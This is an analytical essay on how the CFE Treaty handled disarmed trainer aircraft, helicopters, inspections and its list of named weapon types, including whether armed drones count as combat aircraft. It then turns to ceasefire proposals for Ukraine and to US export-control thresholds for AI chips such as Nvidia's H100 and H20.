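For helicopters only, inspectors could ask the host to switch on any component of the weapon system while they watched, though the host could refuse. The request made more sense for helicopters because a converted one could keep its guns and unguided rockets, along with some sights and control panels, while a disarmed trainer should have had no weapon components left to switch on. Turning on a helicopter's control panel might show that it fired only unguided rockets.

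The host could also cover individual sensitive items. The State Department's commentary, in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, says this right applied only where it did not conflict with the rest of the treaty. Presumably, an air force could cover a secret radio but not the space from which a gunsight had been removed.

Before leaving, the team had to write a factual report listing the aircraft it had seen and any serial numbers it had recorded. The escorts had an hour to add comments and countersign the report.

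### Why inspectors could not watch the work

Inspectors could check a disarmed aircraft but had no right to watch mechanics disarm it. They could, however, watch the entire process when a state destroyed a tank or a fighter.

In practice the difference was smaller than it looks. Harahan and Kuhn describe the inspections in *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, their history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, the US Defense Department body that carried out American inspections. According to their account, which FAS reproduces, inspectors at a destruction site typically recorded serial numbers, watched the destruction of one or two pieces and went home. They or another team returned at the end to check the remains. Staying throughout would have been expensive, and they were mainly interested in the final result.

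A disarmed trainer also remained in one piece, so inspectors could examine it again years later. But they would not know where the removed parts had gone, because neither protocol required a state to destroy or account for the sights, launchers and control panels it took out. An air force could lawfully have stored them.

### Thirty days to object

After certifying the ten MiG-23Us, the government had seven days to notify the other parties that it had finished. This notice repeated the serial numbers and gave the actual dates and the aircraft's new units. The other parties had 30 days from receiving it to declare an "ambiguity", the treaty's word for an unresolved question of fact. If nobody did, the reclassification was complete, even without an inspection.

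| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Information package for the model | At least 42 days before mechanics disarmed the first aircraft |
| Notice of certification | At least 15 days before certification |
| Notice from the inspecting state | At least 96 hours before its team arrived |
| Inspection | Up to two days |
| Notice of completion | Within seven days after certification |
| Objections | Within 30 days after receipt of the notice of completion |

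The first aircraft of a model therefore took more than ten weeks, plus the time for the work itself. Later aircraft took a little over six weeks.

It is not quite clear when an aircraft left the count. Under the protocol, the process is complete once the state has carried out the certification procedures, "provided that" nobody objects within the 30 days. On that wording, the MiG-23Us might have left the count on the day of certification and returned to it if someone objected. The State Department thought the process was complete only when the 30 days were over. The extra month could matter to an air force that was at its ceiling and waiting to bring in new fighters. It could also have mattered in November 1995, when the period for reclassifying trainers ended, because an aircraft certified in the last week would have been on time under the first reading but late under the State Department's.

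### Safeguard or veto

The right to object made up for some of the limits on inspection. Inspectors could not watch the work, and some governments might not have had an inspector on the team. A government that later noticed a mismatch between the photographs and the inspection report could still object.

But the protocols set no standard for what counted as an ambiguity. The objecting state did not have to inspect the aircraft or produce evidence, and it faced no deadline for settling the matter. The State Department acknowledged that one state could "unilaterally delay and even prevent" a reclassification by raising an ambiguity and never resolving it. The department's commentary on helicopters, in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, reaches the same conclusion.

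The State Department pointed out that the parties could take such a case to the Joint Consultative Group. This was a weak remedy because the objecting state could block a consensus there, so every party legally had a veto.

Fear of retaliation would have done little to deter NATO states from objecting to the certification of trainers. They had no trainers of their own on the list, so an eastern government could not have answered an American objection by blocking the certification of American trainers. It could have blocked the certification of helicopters instead, but few NATO states had any reason to certify helicopters.

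The veto had limited force because it applied to only one way of reducing the count. If another state blocked certification of the ten MiG-23Us, their owner could still meet its limit by cutting them up, though it would lose ten useful trainers. The inspection rules for destroyed equipment contain no 30-day period for objections. An objection just before the deadline would have caused more difficulty, since it would have left little time to arrange anything else.

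Most good-faith disputes should have been easy to settle. Under the inspection rules, both sides had to resolve questions on the spot if they could, and the escorts had to provide clarifications promptly. If inspectors were still unsatisfied, they could take instant photographs and attach them to their report. For a trainer aircraft, the remedy might have been to open one more panel or cut one more cable. Disputes over principle, such as whether a display that pilots used for navigation was also aiming equipment, would have been harder to settle.

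### Later checks

Inspections continued after certification. Whenever inspectors visited a military unit and the escorts presented a trainer as certified and unarmed, the inspectors could enter its cockpit and have panels removed, as they could during the original certification.

Inspectors had much closer access to disarmed aircraft such as the MiG-23U than to ordinary weapons, including modern fighters. Normally they could examine equipment only as closely as needed to confirm how many items there were and their type, model or version. The State Department gave the example of the F-16, which the treaty listed without distinguishing between versions. Inspectors could count F-16s but could not demand a closer look to learn whether one was an A or a C.

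The same applied to any support helicopter of a type that was, or had ever been, on the list of multi-purpose attack helicopters, whether or not the individual helicopter had ever carried missiles. Every Mi-8 that a state declared as a support helicopter was open to internal inspection, as were the exempt Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks. Because the rule included the words "or has been", a state could not avoid internal inspection of its helicopters by getting their type removed from the list.

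Inspections of American ambulances show why this right mattered. The treaty gave inspectors no right to look inside armoured ambulances. At the Hohenfels training centre in Germany in June 1993, Ukrainian inspectors asked to see inside ambulances built on the M113 carrier, and the American escort refused, according to FAS's *Multinational Teams*. The Ukrainians wrote in their report that they could not confirm that the vehicles were ambulances. A year later, at an American depot in Livorno, Italy, technicians accidentally left some ambulance doors open, and Hungarian inspectors saw that nobody had yet converted the vehicles. The site commander showed them papers confirming that the conversion kits were on order, and the Hungarians made no comment in their report. If the same rules had applied to disarmed trainers, other governments would have had to accept much of what the owner said about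 them without being able to check it.

### The gap at airfields without limited equipment

Inspectors had the right to look inside the aircraft, but they could not always get to them. A host state had to admit them to a unit or airfield only if it regularly held equipment that counted against the limits, and certified trainers and support helicopters did not count. If a state kept all its certified trainers at an airfield with nothing else on it, inspectors could reach them only through a challenge inspection, which the state could refuse.

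The negotiators seem to have recognized part of this problem. They defined a military airfield broadly enough to include one where at least six aircraft "subject to internal inspection" regularly flew. But another clause opened an airfield to routine visits only if some equipment limited by the treaty was there.

The gap may not have mattered much at fighter bases, because air regiments commonly kept a few two-seaters alongside their single-seat aircraft. It mattered more for flying schools and for units that flew only transport helicopters.

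FAS's *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* reports that American teams carried out six challenge inspections in the three years of reductions. One was in April 1994 at Arkhangelsk in northern Russia, an area with coastal defence and naval aviation forces that were not open to routine visits. Russia allowed the inspection, though it could have refused.

### The record of inspections

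The number and locations of certification inspections are uncertain, partly because the confidentiality rule barred anyone from publishing information from an inspection without the consent of the state that carried it out. The number may well have been small, since the trainer procedure served mainly the eastern group and few states had surplus helicopters.

Figures for other inspections give some idea of the overall scale. Besides the six challenge inspections, American teams made 45 visits to declared sites from November 1992 to 1995. According to FAS, NATO states led 83 multinational inspection teams in Eastern Europe between the start of 1993 and June 1994. These teams included inspectors from former Warsaw Pact countries, so a Polish or Czech officer who had worked with Soviet aircraft could help a western team.

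The American teams declared seven ambiguities in their 51 visits, or about one for every seven visits. Most were about which parts of a base the inspectors could enter. Belarusian officials, for example, maintained that the host alone decided where an inspectable site ended. At Khmelnitskiy in Ukraine in May 1993, escorts kept a team away from three of a brigade's four battalions. In each case the inspectors noted the problem and finished their work. Governments were therefore willing to declare ambiguities, but usually over access. Unlike an ambiguity over a certification, one at a declared site did not automatically affect the host's count.

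The case most relevant to rearming occurred at the 10th Aviation Base in Stryy, Ukraine, in March 1995. Escorts denied an American team access to a storage area inside the base's outer fence but beyond the boundary on the Ukrainian site diagram. It is the kind of place where an air force would keep parts for disarmed aircraft, but there is no sign that it held any.

The regime gave inspectors no practical way to find spare weapon parts, so they had to catch violations by looking at the aircraft. A gunsight or control panel fits in a small crate, and escorts could deny access to any container with a side shorter than two metres, as well as to rooms with narrow doors. Because the parts were so small, better access would have been of limited help.

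Later inspections of helicopter units gave them the opportunity. In one undated example from the Belarusian Ministry of Defence's *Arms Control Issues*, five Canadians and one inspector each from Poland, Ukraine and the United States visited the 181st Combat Helicopter Airbase. The ministry reported that the amount of limited equipment matched the declared figures. That result concerns the number of attack helicopters and doesn't show how closely the team looked inside any others.

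### Detecting rearmed aircraft

An inspector would probably have recognised a fully rearmed trainer, because launchers under the wings are visible from outside and a gunsight or weapon panel in the cockpit would have stood out when compared with the photographs. A partly rearmed aircraft would have been harder to spot. Mechanics could have repaired the wiring behind the panels and kept the sights and launchers in storage until the last moment. To detect this, an inspector would have had to ask for the right panel to be opened and notice new cable where there should have been a gap.

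Inspectors were more likely to reach a base where aircraft had been rearmed if the state was cheating at several bases. From 1996, each state had to accept visits each year to 15 percent of its inspectable units and sites. If a state with 40 inspectable air bases rearmed aircraft at five of them, inspectors visiting six randomly chosen bases a year would have about a 58 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five in the first year, and about 82 percent over two years. If the state cheated at only one base, the chance would be 15 percent a year. Real inspectors could do better because the notices told them which units had certified aircraft, or worse if governments wanted to use most of their visits on tank regiments.

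The host also had time to react, because it learned at least 36 hours ahead that a team was coming, though not which base the team would choose. Inspectors usually reached the base within nine hours of naming it. Harahan and Kuhn thought this timetable left very little time to hide large quantities of equipment. This is convincing for a tank regiment, but pilots could fly a dozen trainers to another airfield in an hour.

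The treaty dealt with this better for helicopters than for trainers. If a base had fewer combat helicopters than its government had last reported, the escorts had to explain where the others were. If more than 15 percent were missing, the inspectors could follow them to the new location. Both rules cover attack and support helicopters, but neither mentions certified trainers. Inspectors could still notice that trainers were missing, because the escorts had to brief them on how many were at the site.

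A state that rearmed its trainers slowly would have given inspectors more time to catch it. Rearming hundreds of them would have taken months and involved many mechanics at many bases, and inspectors would have made new visits each year. A state that rearmed in a crisis, a few weeks before an attack, would have been more likely to finish before inspectors came. But it would have gained little combat strength, and the movement of tanks and fuel would probably have alarmed other governments more.

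Helicopters were easier to rearm than trainers and more useful in battle, and inspectors would have found them harder to judge. Any weapon sight in a certified trainer was suspicious, but a support helicopter could lawfully have sights for its guns and rockets. An inspector might have needed to see a panel switched on to tell whether it could also launch a guided missile, and the host could refuse to switch it on.

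## The list of named models and the problem of new weapons

The Protocol on Existing Types named the models that negotiators had already classified, so inspectors usually did not have to decide for themselves whether a vehicle weighed 16.5 tonnes or carried a full squad. It also settled awkward cases such as the BMP-3, and governments could not reopen these at each inspection.

The list covered only equipment that existed on 19 November 1990, so it could not replace the definitions. With a list alone, a state could have avoided the limits by building a new tank and giving it a new name.

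### What the lists contained

The protocol's first section lists more than 240 types that counted against the ceilings. Its second section lists the types that states only had to report, such as look-alikes and primary trainers. The table gives a rough count of the different names in FAS's copy, next to the equipment that the 22 states declared at signature.

| Category | Names on the list | Pieces declared | Average per name |
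|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 21 | 58,282 | 2,800 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 73 | 77,402 | 1,100 |
| Artillery | about 100 | 47,573 | 480 |
| Combat aircraft | 51 | 14,311 | 280 |
| Attack helicopters | 15 | 3,437 | 230 |

Individual entries vary widely around these averages, since the list includes both the T-72 and a Škoda howitzer from 1914. But the averages show how much could depend on a single entry, especially for tanks.

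Each list has two unlabelled columns. The left column broadly corresponds to the equipment of the NATO states and the right to that of the eastern states, although the 22 governments never formally agreed on this division. The T-72 and the L-39 appear in both columns because Germany had inherited East German equipment.

### The type rule

To avoid naming every variant of every weapon, the negotiators listed only basic types where possible. Under the type rule, all models and versions of a listed type counted as that type. For example, the entry "M-60" covered the American M-60A1, M-60A1 Rise/Passive and M-60A3 tanks, which differed slightly but looked much the same from outside.

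The rule also kept the count stable while armies modernised. If the United States had given its M-60A3s a new engine and called them M-60A4s, they would still have counted as battle tanks, and no other government would have had to examine them first.

The rule applied without exception to tanks, heavy armament combat vehicles, artillery and combat aircraft. For troop carriers, it exempted listed look-alikes. The special rules in the helicopter protocol covered attack helicopters.

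The treaty's list of definitions does not include "type", and negotiators drew the lines between types unevenly. The closely related Soviet T-54 and T-55 tanks have separate entries, while a single entry covers every T-72. Where the lines fell usually made no difference, because related models tended to belong in the same category. Russia's T-90, developed from the T-72, was a battle tank whether it counted as a version of the T-72 or as a new type. The distinction mattered when closely related models belonged in different categories, which is why negotiators gave Norway's NM-116 and Germany's Alpha Jet A their own entries.

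None of the lists of equipment outside the ceilings has a type rule, so the gap for primary trainers also existed for helicopters. The American Black Hawk, for example, is on the list of combat support helicopters. If the US Army had brought Black Hawks with guided anti-tank missiles and a sighting system to Germany, they would have met the definition of an attack helicopter, and the Black Hawk's existing entry would have given Washington little basis for excluding them from the count.

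### Photographs and technical data

An inspector who had never seen a vehicle could hardly identify it from its name alone, so for each type on the lists, a state had to choose one model as the "exemplar" and supply photographs of it from the front, the top and one side. Other versions needed their own photographs only if they looked significantly different from outside. One set of photographs could therefore cover several versions, such as variants of the M-60, and the caption had to name them all.

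The protocol required the photographs to be sharp black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimetres. The equipment had to fill at least 80 percent of the frame in one direction and stand out from the background. The camera had to be level with the equipment, directly in line with it for the front view and at a right angle to it for the side view, because an oblique view would have distorted its proportions.

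Each photograph also had to include a measuring gauge with alternating black and white sections, each half a metre long. If one section measured a centimetre on the print and a tank's hull measured 14 centimetres, the hull was about 7 metres long. An inspector could use these measurements to distinguish two similar vehicles, or to check whether a vehicle in a shed matched the one in the photograph.

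States exchanged very little technical data. They gave only the figures used in the definitions, such as calibre and unladen weight, and for combat aircraft, helicopters and bridge-laying vehicles they gave only names. This probably made agreement easier, since governments did not have to reveal the thickness of a tank's armour or the range of a radar. But states could not use the data to judge how powerful a weapon was beyond what the definitions measured.

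The 22 states agreed to the lists and to the kinds of data they would exchange, but not to one another's figures. Poland and the Soviet Union could have given different weights for the T-72, and a third government could have disputed both while still accepting the T-72 as a listed tank. That dispute would not have changed the count, because the T-72 was listed, but a similar dispute over a new vehicle near the 16.5-tonne threshold could have decided its category.

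### When a new model entered service

A state had to notify all the others when a new type entered service with its armed forces in the treaty area. It also had to notify them of new versions of listed types, even though the type rule already settled how most of these counted. Each notice had to include technical data and photographs. These duties applied provisionally from signature, so governments could not bring in new weapons unannounced during the long wait for ratification.

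The Eurofighter, for example, first entered service in 2003 and was not a version of anything on the 1990 list. Under the protocol, Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain each had to give notice of it when their own air force received it. An improved Leopard 2 also required a notice, but it counted automatically as a Leopard 2.

Countries had to report a new model only once it entered service inside the treaty area. The United States did not have to report a new tank kept in Texas, nor the Soviet Union one kept in Siberia. Prototypes used solely for research were also exempt. Other governments could therefore learn about a weapon officially only after its owner had spent years developing it, when changing the design to avoid a limit would have been expensive.

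The parties had to begin work in the Joint Consultative Group on updating the list within 60 days of a notice, but the treaty set no deadline for finishing. The analysis that the White House sent to the Senate says at one point that they had to finish within 60 days, but the protocol requires them only to "initiate update actions" in that time.

The treaty classed updates to the lists as minor technical matters rather than amendments, so national parliaments did not have to ratify them. Yet adding a model could determine whether thousands of future vehicles counted toward the limits. If ratification had been required, a single slow parliament could have kept the lists out of date for years.

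Because the group decided by consensus, one government could keep a weapon off the list. The limits would still have covered the weapon if it met the treaty's definition, but other governments would have had to argue that it did, without a listing to cite. Blocking an entry was therefore most useful to a state whose weapon was a borderline case.

### Unreported weapons and the French VBC-90

Suppose inspectors found an armoured vehicle that matched none of the photographs and that its owner had never reported. Their government could demand an explanation, directly or in the Joint Consultative Group. The owner might have a good answer, such as that the vehicle was a prototype or an old model with extra equipment on the outside. If the answer did not satisfy the other governments, no court or independent panel could rule on what the vehicle was, and nothing in the process could force the owner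 to correct an omission.

France's VBC-90 was legitimately missing from the list, which covers only equipment "in service" with conventional armed forces. The treaty's definition of "in service" excludes internal security organisations, such as the French paramilitary forces that had the vehicle. If France had transferred some VBC-90s to its army, it would have had to notify the other parties, and all the parties would have had to start adding the vehicle to the list.

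"In service" and "limited" were separate tests, so a weapon could meet only one of them. A paramilitary force's tanks counted toward the limits although they were not in service, and the Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters were in service but exempt.

### How the lists aged

It is uncertain how often the parties updated the lists or which entries they disputed. They could have dealt with such problems at the review conferences, which the treaty required every five years, but by then they had larger disagreements. A 2006 OSCE press release on one of these conferences mainly concerned the adapted treaty, which only four states had ratified. OSCE's *Statement by the Chairperson of the Joint Consultative Group* (2010) reported that the original treaty was "not being implemented to its full capacity". The parties also differed on what the group should do to restore it.

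Keeping the list current was bound to become harder after December 2007, when Russia stopped providing treaty data. The Su-34 and Su-35 combat aircraft and the Ka-52 attack helicopter joined Russian forces in numbers after that date. They were armed for the tasks in the treaty's definitions, so they would have counted toward the limits if Russia had still been applying them. But other governments could no longer expect Russia to provide notices and photographs of them. Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group until 2015, so in principle it could have blocked updates to a list it no longer used.

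The 1999 *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* kept the Protocol on Existing Types and left the definitions of all five weapon categories unchanged, although the parties could have revised them. It deleted the definition of a "group of States Parties" because national ceilings were to replace the ceilings for the two groups. The protocol's two columns would then have had only historical meaning.

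The treaty's definitions still affect some military paperwork. The U.S. Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (2020), an instruction for American air bases, requires units to account each year for both the equipment the treaty limits and the equipment it only requires members to report. Treaty officers must give the location of each aircraft by tail number. The Air Force certified the instruction as current in April 2025, 17 months after NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty.

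### Are armed drones combat aircraft?

The most important weapons missing from the lists are armed drones. The treaty's definition of a combat aircraft requires fixed or swing wings and weapons to engage targets, but does not mention a pilot. A large drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which carries guided missiles and bombs and returns to base after a mission, seems to fit this definition as well as a fighter does.

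The treaty's treatment of future weapons supports the same conclusion. The limits cover combat aircraft that states develop later, and negotiators added "other weapons of destruction" to include new technology. The treaty let states convert some surplus combat aircraft into target drones, so negotiators knew that aircraft could fly without pilots. They could easily have restricted the definition to aircraft with crews.

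The best argument against counting drones is that nobody in 1990 seems to have meant to include them. Every combat aircraft on the list has a cockpit. Aircraft also left the count when their owners turned them into target drones, but this is weak evidence for excluding armed drones because target drones carry no weapons. On the treaty's wording alone, the case for counting a Reaper is stronger than the case against.

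If the Reaper counted, an unarmed surveillance drone could also count because another version of it carried missiles, just as reconnaissance versions of fighters counted.

Small drones fit the definitions much less well. A quadcopter that drops grenades literally meets the treaty's definition of a combat helicopter, a "rotary wing aircraft armed and equipped to engage targets". Without guided weapons, it would count as a combat support helicopter. An army would have to report it in the same category as large helicopters such as the Chinook, but the treaty would not limit how many it could own.

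First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera and usually crashes into the target, are even harder to classify. They don't fit the category of attack helicopters, which use guided weapons, because each drone is itself a guided weapon. The same problem arises with larger one-way attack drones with fixed wings, which SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* describes as increasingly similar to short-range missiles. Cruise missiles also have wings and engines, but the treaty's parties did not list them as combat aircraft.

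One-way drones now do much of what artillery did in 1990, but the artillery definition does not clearly cover them either. If its general description took precedence over the measurements, a government could claim that a truck full of attack drones was artillery. However, the description also requires a "large calibre", and a drone on a launch rail has no calibre in the usual sense.

### The UN Register's answer

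The UN's voluntary Register of Conventional Arms now explicitly includes armed drones. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Armed uncrewed systems*, the Register's category for combat aircraft has a separate entry for unmanned ones. This entry covers fixed-wing and swing-wing aircraft "designed, equipped or modified" to use the same weapons that the CFE Treaty lists for combat aircraft. A second entry covers unmanned rotary-wing aircraft with guided or unguided weapons and an integrated system for aiming them.

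Experts wrote these entries by keeping most of the CFE wording and adding "unmanned". The addition can support either side of the argument about whether the treaty covered drones. It may mean that the old wording did not cover them, or only that governments wanted to remove any doubt.

The new text works well for a Reaper and less well for cheap drones. A quadcopter with a camera and a grenade release may not have an "integrated fire control and aiming system". One-way drones are still a problem because they do not fire anything. The Register has a separate category for missiles that could cover some of these weapons, but the CFE Treaty has no such category.

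Extending the categories further is difficult. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, identified 60 programmes for uncrewed maritime systems in 17 countries and more than 40 attacks with such systems between 2019 and 2024. Most of these systems fell outside the Register because of their technical characteristics. Russia has expressed scepticism about widening the Register's scope, according to a United Nations transcript. The Register is a voluntary exchange of information, and governments would have more reason to resist a definition that could force them to scrap weapons.

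### Reusing the categories in Ukraine

Some proposals for ending the war in Ukraine still use the CFE categories, even after the treaty's collapse. Loïc Simonet, a researcher at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs who worked on the treaty as a French adviser, made the most direct case for using them again in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025). He argued that a "mini-CFE" could support a ceasefire. It would limit heavy weapons in agreed areas and require both sides to withdraw some of them, exchange data and accept inspections.

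He argues partly from the nature of the war, which he describes as a land-heavy, conventional conflict, and partly from precedent. The arms control agreement that followed the Dayton peace accords used the same five categories and, by his figures, led to the destruction of 6,580 heavy weapons. The parties would not have to invent definitions from scratch, since Russia and Ukraine both worked with the old ones for years.

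Finabel's *The crisis of conventional arms control in Europe and emerging technologies* (2021), a paper from a European centre for cooperation between armies, concluded that new technology had changed warfare and made the existing agreements obsolete. Simonet partly agrees, since he would add drones to the five categories. Tanks and artillery still matter in Ukraine, so "obsolete" goes too far. But an agreement that limited tanks and left out drones would encourage both armies to move money from tanks to drones.

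Limiting drones would be much harder than adding a sixth heading to the treaty. Ukraine says it can produce four million first-person-view drones a year, according to Defense News' *Ukraine peace plan scares the bejesus out of us, officials say* (2025). At that rate, it could make 6,800 drones in about 15 hours, which is as many as the combat aircraft the CFE Treaty allowed an entire alliance. Many armed drones are also commercial models with explosives attached. A list of named models would soon be out of date, photographs would not show whether a camera drone belonged to a military, and inspectors could not search every box large enough to hold one.

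A workable agreement might therefore cover only large drones that need runways or vehicle launchers, much as the CFE Treaty counted 120 mm mortars but not 82 mm ones. This would leave out the small drones that have made the front dangerous. The parties could try to ban these drones within a certain distance of the ceasefire line, but inspectors would struggle to find them.

In the Istanbul talks of spring 2022, Russia demanded that Ukraine keep no more than 342 tanks, 1,029 armoured combat vehicles, 519 artillery pieces and 102 combat and auxiliary aircraft, according to The Insider. These are recognisably the CFE categories, but the numbers are far lower than the 4,080 tanks and 5,050 armoured combat vehicles Ukraine received when the Soviet successor states divided their CFE limits in 1992. Unlike the CFE Treaty, the Istanbul draft also restricted the range of missiles, as bne IntelliNews'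 *Ukraine rejects three key points, Russia accepts some initial points* reports.

Ukraine objects to such limits because they would weaken its defence, however well they defined a tank. The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings for two alliances, while the Istanbul figures would have left Ukraine weak compared with the neighbour that had just invaded it. In November 2025 The Moscow Times reported that Ukraine had dismissed Russia's demands, including limits on Ukraine's military, as non-starters.

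The plans negotiators discussed in late 2025 emphasised soldiers more than weapons. One draft capped Ukraine's armed forces at 600,000 and a later one at 800,000. The European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, wanted no cap. A critic in Defense News argued that even the higher cap would restrict training, the rotation of tired units and Ukraine's ability to mobilise if the ceasefire failed. Soldiers are also harder to count than tanks, and a country can call up reservists faster than it can build tanks.

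Geography would also make equal limits hard to design. Russia could move weapons out of any zone around the front line and bring them back by rail, as the Soviet Union had moved weapons beyond the Urals. Ukraine has much less territory for a reserve. Bosnia is an imperfect precedent for the same reason, and because a NATO-led force of about 60,000 was there to enforce the peace while the parties reduced their weapons.

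Some analysts doubt that a ceasefire would make Ukraine safer. Smith, Lutsevych and colleagues (2026), in *How a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire could imperil Ukrainian and European security*, treat it as a source of risk to both Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A mini-CFE could reduce that risk if inspectors gave early warning of a new attack, but could increase it if Ukraine kept to its limits while Russia stopped reporting, as Russia did in 2007.

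## How US export rules define a controlled AI chip

The United States controls AI chips mainly by their measured performance and has no list of named models like the CFE Treaty's. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send a chip above certain thresholds to China or a number of other countries. The thresholds are in entry 3A090 of the department's control list. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added that entry in October 2022 to limit China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance.

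The entry covers any processor that reaches the thresholds, including chips that a company designs for its own use and graphics processors, which do much of the world's AI computing. It applies to new chip models automatically, so officials do not have to learn of each one and add it to a list.

### Total processing performance

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. Total processing performance measures how fast a chip can do this, adjusted for the precision of the numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

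Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations, so the speed on a data sheet usually already includes the doubling. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter applies the formula to each and adds up the results.

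Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels out this difference, so a maker cannot change the result by quoting the speed at a different bit length. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 at 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the results still differ, the highest one counts.

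The exporter must calculate a chip's performance from the highest theoretical speed that the manufacturer claims, even if the chip never reaches it in practice. But the calculation excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which manufacturers often advertise on data sheets as a doubling of performance.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without skipping zeros. Its total processing performance is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, can do 296 trillion, for a total of 2,368.

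### Performance density

Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a chipmaker cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this second measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. It also divided controlled chips into two tiers.

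| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The next table applies the thresholds to four Nvidia data-centre chips, using approximate published specifications.

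| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Silicon area | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Upper |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Upper |
| L4 | 242.5 trillion | 1,940 | 294 mm² | 6.6 | Upper |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Neither |

The density threshold brings small, efficient chips such as the L4 under the controls. The L4 is slower than the H20, but three of them could match an A100 on paper. Regulators may have modelled the upper-tier thresholds for performance and density on the A100, which exceeds both by only a few percent.

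The H20 narrowly avoids the lower tier because its total processing performance is 32 below 2,400 and its density is a little below 3.2. Nvidia achieved this by using the same large piece of silicon as the H100 and switching much of it off. A chip designed from scratch to match the H20's speed would need more than 740 mm² of modern silicon to stay outside the tier, so the density rule makes permitted chips expensive to produce for their speed.

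Chips with a total processing performance below 1,600 are outside both tiers, whatever their performance density. Ten chips just under that limit would roughly match the total processing performance of one H100, though the buyer would need more servers, power and connections to use them together.

### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule had a different second test. It controlled a chip only if the chip reached 4,800 on an earlier version of the performance measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Developers train large AI models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend time waiting.

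A chip was controlled only if it met both tests, so a maker could escape the control by lowering one figure. Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the H800, an H100 with its connection speed cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both kept the full AI processing speed of the originals.

The bureau concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, removed the transfer-rate test, as the National Law Review noted. The A800 and H800 then needed licences because of their processing performance alone. In the rule's explanation, the bureau told one public commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, but the new definition does not contain one.

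### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Dropping the connection test let Nvidia give the H20 the H100's full connection speed of 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350, because neither total processing performance nor density takes memory into account.

Memory speed matters most when a finished model is answering questions. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 could read through them at most 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could answer a single user slightly faster, although its total processing performance is only 15 percent of the H100's. The H100 has the advantage when serving many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then supports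 much more calculation.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked chips that AI processors use. The controls cover memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, but they exempt memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Chinese companies could therefore still buy H20s containing 96 gigabytes of this memory, although they could not freely buy it for their own AI chips.

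In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected this to cost it up to $5.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government imposed the requirement by letter, without changing the published thresholds. Press reports put the new memory bandwidth limit at about 1,400 GB/s, and within months Nvidia had prepared another chip for China with 1,398 GB/s. In July the government changed its position, and Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences for the H20.

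### Chips not designed for data centres

Video game graphics cards use much the same technology as AI chips, so thresholds for data-centre chips could easily cover them too. The rules therefore exempt a chip if it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and its total processing performance is below 4,800. The bureau added this exemption in 2023 to keep its thresholds from covering more and more consumer products as they became faster.

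Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a total processing performance of about 5,285, which is too high for the exemption. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700. It later made a Chinese version of the RTX 5090 too, the RTX 5090 D, which scores about 4,750 compared with the original's 6,700 or so.

The RTX 4090 D has a performance density of about 7.7, which would put it in the upper tier if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres. The rules can therefore treat two chips with identical hardware differently because of how the maker markets them, even though a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server.

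A gaming card above 4,800 does not necessarily need a full licence. In 2023 the bureau created a simpler procedure for such cards and for lower-tier data-centre chips. Before a first shipment to China, the exporter had to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to object. Sales to military users did not qualify. The procedure let officials examine chips near the limits without requiring a licence for every sale.

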